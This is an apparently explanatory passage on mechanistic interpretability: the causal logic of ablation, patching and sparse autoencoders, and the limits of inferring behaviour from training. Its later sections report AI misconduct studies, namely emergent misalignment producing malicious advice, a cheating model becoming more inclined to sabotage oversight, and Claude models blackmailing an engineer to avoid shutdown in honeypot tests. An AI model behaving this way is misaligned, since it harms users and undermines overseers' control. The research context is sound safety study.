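A control model, trained for the same 5,000 steps but with an equal number of random tokens left out of the loss, repeated sequences almost as well as the ordinary model, so training on fewer tokens does not by itself explain the drop in copying. When copying was suppressed, a measure very similar to the one Chen, Luo and Pan used got worse during training, but the model still learned to do the tasks.

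Their evidence therefore supports a link between induction heads and copying from context much more strongly than a link with in-context learning in general. Şahin and colleagues' experiment is also limited, because accuracy was low on many tasks, the main comparison used one seed, and some copying remained. On three tasks with whole sentences, the model with suppressed copying scored 9.4%, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary model, although it did better than the ordinary model when the examples did not contain the answer.

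Switching off heads in a trained model gives more direct evidence. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that Crosbie and Shutova removed a small share of the strongest induction heads and reduced the benefit of examples in the prompt by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. This can be true even if Şahin and colleagues are right, because a model may come to rely on induction heads for something it could have learned to do without them. Other parts of the model also contribute. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that switching off the top induction head in a Pythia model with 70 million weights lowered a copying score by 1.41, while switching off the block of ordinary neurons in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

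### Tracing refusal

Induction heads are unusually well understood, but for most behaviour that worries a developer, nobody knows which component to trace. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to avoid this problem for refusal by tracing a simple equation instead of a component. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with about three billion weights.

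The researchers began with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes the model's activations as a few active features out of thousands. They kept 75 features that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. They then fitted an equation that predicts how likely the model is to answer "I can't", with a coefficient for each feature. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they simulated one training step and estimated how it would change the coefficients.

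The results suggest that a single example can affect features for very different subjects. When the researchers simulated training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, features for violent scenes became more strongly associated with refusal, as expected, but a feature for questions about copyright permission moved towards compliance.

But these are effects on the equation, which is a rough summary of the model. The equation predicted with 64% to 70% accuracy whether the model would refuse. On the mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common response. A fine-tuning example could also change refusal through features outside the 75, which the method would not detect. One simulated step does not show what happens over a whole fine-tuning run, in which later examples may undo the effect of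 earlier ones.

Habibi and colleagues did retrain the model. After fine-tuning on all 200 examples, it responded appropriately to 79.5% of 200 test prompts, as judged by another AI model. When, before fine-tuning, they removed the examples that an automatic rule had flagged, it scored 80.0%, one prompt more. When people reviewed the flagged examples and decided which to remove, it scored 84.0%, nine prompts more than with all 200 examples. The original model had scored 85.0%, although it refused far fewer of the harmful prompts.

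They used one seed, and the prompts they used to select examples overlapped with those they used for testing. Unlike Chen, Luo and Pan, they did not run a control that removed the same number of examples at random. Most of the improvement came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests, and fine-tuning on fewer refusals might have had that effect whichever refusals they removed.

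## What changing a model's components establishes

Knowing which training examples built a component is useful only if the component does what the researcher thinks it does. The obvious way to check is to change the component in the trained model and see whether the behaviour changes. The second engineer did this when he subtracted his direction and the lighthouses almost disappeared. Such experiments leave little doubt that the change had an effect, but it is much harder to work out from them how the unmodified model produced lighthouses.

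### Ablation, patching and steering

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat a trained model as a causal graph, in which each activation depends by a known formula on earlier ones. To intervene, a researcher runs the model on some input, overwrites an activation h with a chosen value h̃, and lets the model compute everything after that point in the usual way. The weights, the input and the earlier activations stay as they were. The notation for this is do(h := h̃). If Y is the outcome the researcher measures, then

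average effect = E[Y | do(h := h̃)] − E[Y]

where E stands for the average over a stated set of inputs.

The common methods differ in what replaces h. In ablation, h̃ carries no information about the input. It may be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). In activation patching, h̃ is the component's activation on a second, carefully chosen input. In steering, h̃ is h plus some multiple of a direction.

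Suppose the strength of the second engineer's direction is h, and the model's score for the word "lighthouse" is 2h + b, where b comes from the rest of the model. (The model computes a score for every possible next word and then turns the scores into probabilities.) He tries three prompts:

| | Lost password (h = 3, b = 1) | Soup recipe (h = 1, b = 0) | Tides (h = 2, b = 2) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
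| No change | 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| h set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| h set to its average, 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| h raised by 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Setting h to zero lowers the average score by 4. Setting h to its average value leaves the average score unchanged, although the score changes on two of the three prompts. If the engineer reports only that he "removed the direction", readers can't tell which he did, even though the choice determines whether the direction looks important or useless.

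For patching, he could copy the direction's strength on the password prompt into a run on the soup prompt, whose score would rise from 2 to 6. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, expresses such a result as the share of the difference between two prompts that the patch recovers:

recovery = (patched score − original score) / (other prompt's score − original score)

Here the recovery is (6 − 2)/(7 − 2), or 80%. The other 20% of the difference comes from b.

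### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to refusal. One of its questions is about a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
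| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | This layer's activations predict refusal | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | What change would have made the model refuse this particular jailbreak? | This change would have caused a refusal on this run | The change would do the same on other prompts |

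Activations h are associated with refusal y if p(y | h) differs from p(y). An intervention compares p(y) with p(y | do(h := h̃)). If something earlier in the model affects both h and refusal, the activations could predict refusal very well even though changing them has no effect on it.

Anyone who has a model's weights can test a counterfactual claim about a specific change to its activations by running the same prompt again with that change. Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about this kind of claim when they call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their concern does apply to counterfactuals about concepts. To check that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher has to know which activations amount to recognising harm.

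Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, and to ask whether it is identifiable, meaning that the available evidence and assumptions could determine its value. If several hypotheses fit the results of every intervention a researcher can make on the model, the evidence supports them as a group but doesn't single out any one of them. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The second engineer can identify from his ablation how much less often the model produces lighthouses when he subtracts the direction, but the ablation alone doesn't identify how the unmodified model produces them.

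### A successful patch with the wrong explanation

The engineer also has to find a direction to test. Many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Habibi and colleagues used to study refusal. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies of the method. The autoencoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h as b + Dz. Each column of D is the direction for one feature, and b is now a fixed starting point. Training makes this quantity small:

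‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)

The first part is the error in reconstructing h. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time. Neither part depends on what the model does with h afterwards, so a feature can closely track something in the input even if the model doesn't use that feature.

Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which the activation consists of three numbers. It is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. The model's output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first number doesn't affect the output, and the second is zero on ordinary inputs, so the third number alone is responsible for the difference in output.

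Now suppose that a researcher suspects the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. To patch it from A into B, she measures how far A and B differ along v and adds that difference to B:

B + v(v · (A − B)) = (0, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0)

The output rises from 0 to 1, its value for input A, so the patch recovers 100% of the difference in output without changing the third number. The patch uses a difference in a number that doesn't affect the output to activate one that is normally dormant.

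An ablation would seem to confirm the mistake. If the researcher removes v from A, she gets (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Patching and ablation agree here because both disturb the second number, so they are not independent lines of evidence. Copying the numbers from A to B one at a time gives a better test:

| Copied from A to B | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
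| Second number | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third number | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The example illustrates an argument that Makelov and colleagues made in 2024 about patching in language models. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not suggest that every trained autoencoder fails in this way. But a real activation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a researcher who doesn't already know which ones matter cannot separate the numbers the model uses from those it doesn't as neatly as in this table.

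### Activations that no input would produce

The patched activation (1, 1, 0) is unnatural because no ordinary input makes the second number 1. Many other interventions also produce unnatural activations. Steering with a large multiple of a direction can push activations far outside their usual range, and editing several features at once may combine features that never occur together. Even if the model responds to such an activation in the same way every time, its response may reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use.

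Edits made through a sparse autoencoder can mislead in another way. A researcher who changes z to z′ and replaces h with b + Dz′ edits a feature but also discards the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and either change could cause the effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using h + D(z′ − z) instead, which keeps that part. Leaving z unchanged then gives exactly h, so any effect comes from the edit. They add that even this method does not guarantee a natural activation.

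Replacing a component's activation with one from a real prompt helps, because the component does sometimes have that activation. However, the rest of the model is still processing a different prompt, and the combination may never occur without the intervention. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect of an ablation varied greatly with the prompt that supplied the replacement. They used 15 prompts and averaged the results.

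### When other components compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with seven billion weights on prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's effect on the score of the model's preferred next word in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score. The total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

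For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation may also disrupt the layers that depend on the missing output. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some later MLP layers normally lower the score of the preferred word, and many of them lowered it less after an ablation.

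Suppose a layer adds 4 points to the score. When a researcher ablates it, a later attention layer adds 1 point more than usual and a later block of neurons subtracts 1 point less, so the score falls by only 2 points instead of 4. This compensation surprised McGrath and colleagues because the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have led it to compensate for missing components.

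The sailing novels may have been a backup of this kind for the reward, but the second engineer can notice a backup more easily because he can read the output of every later layer during the ablated run and see which ones have changed. However, McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the later layer only compensated for the lost score or also replaced whatever else the ablated layer would have supplied.

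### More than one explanation passes

Even when an experiment avoids all these problems, its results may fit several explanations. Researchers often explain a behaviour with a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as a graph of components and their causal effects on one another. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. More than one circuit reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also matched the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match several parts of its activations.

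A large model performs tasks that constrain the explanation more, but it also has far more components from which to build rival explanations. Asiaee's results for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 attention heads, suggest that rival explanations can still do almost equally well on the same test. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Patching a circuit of 3 heads recovered 96.4% of the preference for "Mary", and patching one of 13 heads recovered 97.2%.

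Even the list of a model's parts is not settled. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model. The larger ones had features for things that the smaller ones missed, so the smaller ones' lists of features were incomplete. But many features in the larger ones were combinations, such as a feature for Einstein that broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

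The penalty on using many features encourages such combinations. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger autoencoder can learn nine features, one for each pairing, and describe the blue square with a single feature. Whether the model has a "blue square" feature depends partly on how large an autoencoder the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

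### Two audits of published papers

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers in this field often make causal claims without stating the assumptions that would justify them. For activation patching, these include that a patch does not open a dormant route and that the named components account for every route that matters. They object to the habit of reporting a good score, such as a large patching effect, as if that were enough to show that such assumptions hold.

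They first audited ten well-known papers, chosen deliberately and coded by one person. None had a section devoted to its identifying assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions, and three more did so in part. The other two, which did separate them, were both about how such methods fail.

In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. However, they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would normally be in the body of a paper, so this result adds very little to the first. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this is not an audit of full texts. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26). The number of papers that substituted a score for an assumption was 19 or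 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

Lin and Liu think the poor agreement strengthens their case because it suggests that papers do not state their assumptions clearly. A vague coding rule would also produce poor agreement. Their recommendation doesn't depend on the exact counts, however, because one clear example of a misleading patch is enough to show why the assumptions matter.

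They want every abstract to state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should then number the assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Economists already expect something similar of one another. The second engineer's list would include the assumption that subtracting his direction changes nothing else that matters. He could start testing this by checking whether the model still answers questions about passwords and soup as well as before.

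One objection is that such lists would become boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should ask for assumptions that could turn out to be false. They would exempt papers that describe useful engineering and avoid causal language, which is fair as long as readers don't infer a causal claim anyway.

### Stating the quantity and its uncertainty

Asiaee tackles a more basic problem, which is that researchers often report a single number from a few thousand trials and leave it unclear what the number is an estimate of. Asiaee's answer is to define it as

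θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input drawn from a stated collection, I is an intervention drawn from another stated collection, and Y is a score between 0 and 1.

The choice of interventions can determine the result. In one experiment, Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer of an image classifier and tested whether the reduced network still behaved like the original when some neurons' values were replaced with values from a different image. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Reporting only the first figure would mislead readers about how well the reduced network matches the original.

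Researchers also tend to look at results as they come in and stop when they like what they see. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance, and each extra look is another chance to be wrong. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain θ. One simple version uses the margin

√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

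after n trials, where δ is the total risk of error, here 5%. The risks δₙ add up to δ even if the trials go on forever. After 2,000 trials the margin is about 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single look planned in advance. A more elaborate method, which takes account of how little the scores vary, reduced the margin to about 0.005 for the GPT-2 circuits. It needed only 357 trials to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 95% of the preference on average.

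Testing many components creates a similar risk. If a researcher tests all 144 heads and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about seven will pass even if all of them are useless. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted risk by the number of components tested.

These methods make an estimate trustworthy, but Asiaee says they don't show whether an explanation captures the causal structure. In the example with three numbers, the explanation is wrong even though patching v gives full recovery every time, and more trials would only narrow the interval around 100%.

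### Controls that could defeat the claim

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, looks for controls that could expose such an error. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's choice.

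Three kinds of evidence could suggest that it did, and each had its own control. If a few components seemed to be responsible for the effect, the control was a set of other components of the same type, in the same layers and of similar general importance. If patching in activations from the original answer changed the explanation, the control was a patch from a run in which the expert had named a different option. If a direction in the activations indicated which option the expert had named, the control was a direction found by the same procedure after scrambling the labels.

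The last control revealed a problem with the most convincing result that comparison with random directions alone would have missed. In one model, a direction predicted the expert's choice very accurately (R² = 0.95), and changing it had a larger effect than changing a random direction with similar geometry. This held for all three random seeds. But changing the direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named.

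The result also affects the second engineer's odds. His likelihood ratio of 20 assumed that removing an unrelated direction would rarely make the lighthouses disappear. Directions fitted to scrambled labels are a fairer comparison. If removing them would make the lighthouses disappear ten times as often as he assumed, his ratio is only 2, and the probability of his claim falls from 69% to 18%.

No result in the three main models held up when compared with its control. A fourth model passed one test, but the intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts, which could explain why their results differed. Eftekharizadeh chose the tests and controls before seeing the final results. He reports a failure only as "not established", because the model might use the expert's choice in a way the tests could not detect.

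A researcher with several candidate explanations can also choose interventions for which those explanations predict different results. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with their size. A network could succeed by using either shape or colour, and ordinary test images could not show which it used. The researchers changed the images in ways that distinguished the candidates. On average, they needed 13.6 changes per image before the remaining candidates predicted the same result for every other allowed change.

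Their procedure guarantees the right answer about those changes only if one of the candidates is correct. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the guarantee could fail without any warning. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the false guarantees. Cleland accepted the same limit for smoking guns in historical science.

### Are the features real?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles because researchers posit both to explain observable behaviour. They apply a no-miracles argument twice to defend realism about features.

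According to one argument, a good model's accurate predictions about new cases would be a miracle if nothing inside the model corresponded to the structure of the world. By the same reasoning, if a researcher's explanation of the model predicts the activations in every layer and holds up under intervention, it would be a miracle if the explanation did not roughly match what the model does.

The coloured digits show how little follows from the argument's first application. A classifier that reads colour will succeed on the ordinary images, and its success is no miracle, but anyone who concluded that it represents shape would be wrong. Success suggests that the network contains information about some useful feature, but not which one.

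The application to explanations is more persuasive if the tests are hard to pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the model's activations at each stage as well as its outputs. An account of the three-number model based on v would fail that test because it leaves out the third number. But they concede in a footnote that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak. They also believe that each model has a single ideal explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the small networks that several algorithms matched equally well. If ten explanations were equally probable before a test and all of them pass it, each has a probability of at most 10% afterward.

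Being able to change a direction is not enough to show that it plays a part in the model's ordinary computation. The second engineer can add or subtract his direction whenever he likes, and he might appeal to Hacking, who believed in electrons because physicists could spray them. But Hacking was arguing that electrons exist, and nobody doubted that the activations did. Anyone can add any direction to a list of activations, including v, which the three-number model doesn't use.

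Calling the direction v a lighthouse feature is a further claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains that describing a model in terms of features treats its parts as representations, whose function is to carry information about something outside the model and so guide its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three conditions for being a representation from Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry the information, the model must use it, and changing the activations must be able to make the model mistake one input for another. The direction v would pass the obvious experiment for each condition. It distinguishes A from B, removing it changes the output, and patching it into B makes the model respond as if it had received A.

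Hacking's criterion fits better when researchers use a feature as a tool to study something else, as the physicists used electrons to change the charge on a niobium ball. If the engineer could use his direction to predict new effects in unfamiliar prompts, and activations within the normal range were enough to produce them, coincidence would be a poor explanation. He would have good evidence for a real cause inside the model, though he could still be wrong about what it was, as Priestley was about his gas. The feature would be no less real if it turned out to be a combination of other features.

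### Control without an explanation

Many engineers would accept a weaker standard, such as the pragmatic position mentioned in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that an explanation need only let people predict or control a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can remain useful for control after its mechanistic interpretation has failed. If subtracting a direction stops the lighthouses from appearing and does no harm, a developer can reasonably subtract it whether or not the model ever relied on it.

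Controlling a model's behavior may not require an interpretable feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark in which researchers steered a model to answer in a chosen language. A direction computed directly from the difference between average activations scored 84.5 out of 100, while one based on a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the gap may not be due to the autoencoder.

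But a claim of reliable control needs evidence too. In another experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, strengthening a circuit for sentiment raised a model's score on a classification test from 45 to 82 with one wording of the prompt and from 86 to 89 with another. Part of the difference may be that the second wording left less room for improvement. Still, a developer who had tried only the first wording would have expected far too large a gain from the second. In a related reply to the pragmatists, Joshi and colleagues argue that causal reasoning helps to predict when a method that works on one set of prompts will work on others.

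An engineer who only wants to stop the model from mentioning lighthouses should test the repair on the kinds of questions users ask and check what else it changes. If he also wants to claim that this direction caused the model to tell a user who had lost a password about a lighthouse in the fog, he has to rule out dormant routes and rival explanations.

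## Inferring origins from effects, and behaviour from training

Suppose the second engineer shows that his direction did put the lighthouse into that answer. This doesn't show that training built the direction in order to produce lighthouses, because that is a claim about the past and he experimented only on the finished model. The first engineer, once she knows what the reward favoured, may go beyond her own evidence by predicting how the model will behave in situations where nobody has tried it.

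### Two meanings of "function"

Philosophers of biology disagree about what it means to say that the heart's function is to pump blood. On the selected-effect account, this is a statement about history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and X's being there results in Z. Ruth Millikan later tied the idea to reproduction, so that hearts have this function because earlier hearts pumped blood and thereby helped their owners leave offspring with hearts. On this account, a malformed heart that has never pumped blood still has the function of pumping it.

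In Robert Cummins's 1975 causal-role account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability we want to explain in a larger system, regardless of the part's history. A heart's thumping contributes to a clinic's ability to detect faulty valves, so thumping is a function relative to that ability, even though it is not why animals have hearts.

An ablation is direct evidence only about a component's causal role in the trained model. Its result depends on the final weights, not on how they were produced, so the likelihood ratio between two histories that end in the same weights is exactly 1. An ablation can still be indirect evidence about origins. A component that does something intricate and useful is unlikely to have arisen by luck, so finding one makes it more probable that training favoured something about it, though the engineer still has to find out what.

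It may seem odd to speak of selection at all, since training adjusts a single network and breeds no population. But Wright's definition does not require a population. Under the simple update rule, one small step changes the loss on the current examples by about

−η Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ)²

where ∂L/∂wᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i. No term in the sum is negative, so no weight moves in a direction that would by itself have raised the loss. (The more elaborate rules that developers use do not guarantee this.) It is usually safe, then, to say that training shaped a component because some effect of it lowered the loss. The difficulty is that a component has many effects.

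In 1984 Elliott Sober described a child's toy in which balls of several sizes fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom, but they are selected for their size. The lighthouse direction could have a similar history. Perhaps it makes prose more concrete, and it formed because the scoring rule favoured concrete images, with lighthouses as a side effect. The first engineer could check by retraining with a rule that still favours concrete images but gives no credit for lighthouses. If the same direction still forms, it was not selected for producing lighthouses.

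### By-products and leftovers

Evolutionary biologists call by-products of this kind spandrels, and Saphra mentions human chins and musicality as proposed examples. Her essay in The Gradient compares other side effects of training to junk DNA, which makes up most of our genetic code without influencing the body. A tidy structure that a researcher finds in a model may be one that the model never used.

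Other traits had a use and lost it. An avocado's pit is too big for most animals to swallow. In 1982 Daniel Janzen and Paul Martin argued that some tropical American fruits evolved to attract gomphotheres, extinct relatives of the elephant. Animals of that size swallowed avocados whole and dropped the pits in their manure, where new trees could grow. Richard Willson, of the University of Houston, also cites the pronghorn, an antelope-like animal that evolved to outrun American lions and cheetahs. It still runs as fast, though both predators are extinct.

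A botanist could learn what a large pit does for a seedling by experimenting on living avocado trees, but those experiments wouldn't reveal whether gomphotheres once ate the fruit and spread its seeds. The fossil record might, but it could still leave out the role of people. Leachman reports that people in Central America were tending wild avocados as much as 11,000 years ago and deliberately selecting larger ones by 7,500 years ago. The size of today's fruit therefore has at least two causes from different periods. The same can be true of a component of a model, if one stage of training produces it and a later stage preserves it for another reason.

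One might expect that removing a leftover from a model would do no harm. Saphra explains why it could. Suppose some attention heads once helped a model with grammar, and the model then developed a better method that does not rely on them. By that time the old heads may belong to a network in which some components generate noise and others cancel it. Let the score for the correct verb be

5 + n − n

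where the 5 comes from the new method, n from an old head and −n from a component that cancels it. The score is always 5. If an engineer removes the old head, the score falls to 1 on a prompt where n is 4, and rises to 7 on one where n is −2. The model starts to make mistakes, so the head appears important, although it contributes nothing to the choice of verb. Removing the head and the cancelling component together would leave the score at 5 on both prompts.

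The opposite mistake is to dismiss a structure because it has no function now. Saphra's example is webbing, which an animal may evolve for gliding before its descendants can evolve wings. Under one hypothesis, a neural network memorises its inputs early in training and later compresses them, keeping only what it needs for its output. The memorised details would be useless to the finished model, so an ablation at the end of training would not show that the model had needed them to develop.

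### Placing a component

Deciding between these possibilities takes two experiments. One is to retrain the model while preventing the component from forming, and then to test the ability in question. The other is to remove the component from the finished model, together with anything that cancels it, and to check that no other component has compensated. The two results place the component in one of four cells:

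| | Needed now | Not needed now |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed during training** | Working part: retraining without it harms the ability, and so does removing it | Scaffolding: retraining without it harms the ability, but removing it does not |
| **Not needed during training** | Replaceable part: the ability develops without it, but removing it from the finished model does harm | By-product or leftover: neither experiment harms the ability |

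A component's cell depends on which ability is being considered. Induction heads look like a working part for copying repeated text, but more like a replaceable part for learning a task from examples. Şahin and colleagues' model learned such tasks with copying suppressed, yet removing the heads from trained models impaired this kind of learning.

The model may have needed a component in the top left cell early in training, or only once training was finished. Lifting the suppression partway through training, as Chen and colleagues did with BERT's grammatical heads, helps distinguish these cases. If the component then forms late and the ability recovers completely, the model did not need the component earlier.

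Even a component that is clearly in the top left cell may have formed for some reason other than the ability. Both experiments remove the component and observe what happens to the ability, whereas Wright's "because" means that the ability explains why the component is there. Testing that requires removing the pressure to acquire the ability and checking whether the component still forms. Şahin and colleagues came close to doing this for induction heads, most of which failed to develop when copying did little to lower the loss. Their result is much better evidence that training built those heads for copying than any ablation could be.

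Sometimes a few checkpoints are enough to test a guess about origins. Saphra and her coauthors trained text classifiers from many random seeds and found that the finished models fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently. They suspected that training had trapped the models in separate regions of the loss surface. Another possibility was that one cluster consisted of slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. The checkpoints were evidence against this second explanation, because models at the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to the rest of their own cluster as training went on.

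### Narrow training, broad effects

The first engineer infers present behaviour from training. Training records show what the updates pushed the model to do on the training examples. Its behaviour on other inputs depends on how models of that kind generalise, and finding that out requires testing.

In the best-known example of training with a surprising effect, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, with "misalignment" meaning conduct that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends the experiment.

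Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in eight other fields, including law, health and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 questions unrelated to the training, and another model judged whether the answers showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any field led to broad misconduct. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on correct answers did not lead to broad misconduct, so fine-tuning on the subject was not enough to cause it.

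A person who knew only that the developer had used bad car advice would have predicted bad car advice. The experiments replace that guess with a regularity, but it has awkward limits:

- Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misconduct than obviously wrong ones.
- With health advice, mild misconduct appeared when a quarter of the answers were wrong, whereas with code it took three quarters.
- Earlier safety training made little difference to the effect of fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, models without safety training became much more misaligned than models with it.
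- A model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on the misconduct test, although it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

The eight fields also count as fewer than eight independent confirmations, because they share a base model and a way of generating answers. Wang and colleagues think the shared method explains why bad advice had a stronger effect than insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misconduct is uneven across test questions, so even a correct prediction that a model will misbehave broadly does not identify the questions on which it will do so.

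The effect is also easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it for 35 small steps on either secure code or correct health advice. Misconduct fell to 0.1% and 0.5% respectively, so the two models looked almost the same on that test. But after longer training on the same two kinds of data, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Here the training record helped predict a difference that was barely visible on the general test.

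### Broad aims, narrow effects

Anthropic met the opposite problem when it tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something unethical. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down a very similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%, although one would expect such training to nearly solve the problem.

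They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still refused every time, but now tended to discuss the ethics of its situation. Training on the best of these sets reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the data from roughly 30 million tokens to 85 million. A log that recorded only "10,000 refusals of unethical offers" would be consistent with both the 15% result and the 3% one.

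In a third dataset, users described their own ethical problems and the assistant advised them, so the assistant itself did not face a dilemma. Training on three million tokens of this data matched the result from 85 million tokens of refusals. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

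Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching reasons works better than teaching actions alone. That is plausible, but rewriting an answer changes many things at once, so the 19% shows only that the rewriting mattered, not which change was responsible. They acknowledge that they cannot fully explain several of their results.

Their comparison of different tests matters more for predicting conduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the honeypots improved the honeypot scores but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. A developer who reported only the honeypot score, however accurately, would have misled readers about the model's behaviour in general.

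Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour almost everywhere. A reader given only descriptions of the two kinds of training would have expected the opposite, since the character training was meant to change behaviour everywhere.

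Predictions from training can succeed, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the researchers could check whether a method carried over. If a developer says it has trained a model not to mention lighthouses, an auditor should ask for the same kind of evidence, such as how often the model mentions lighthouses when answering questions unlike those in the training data.

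### History as a guide to experiments

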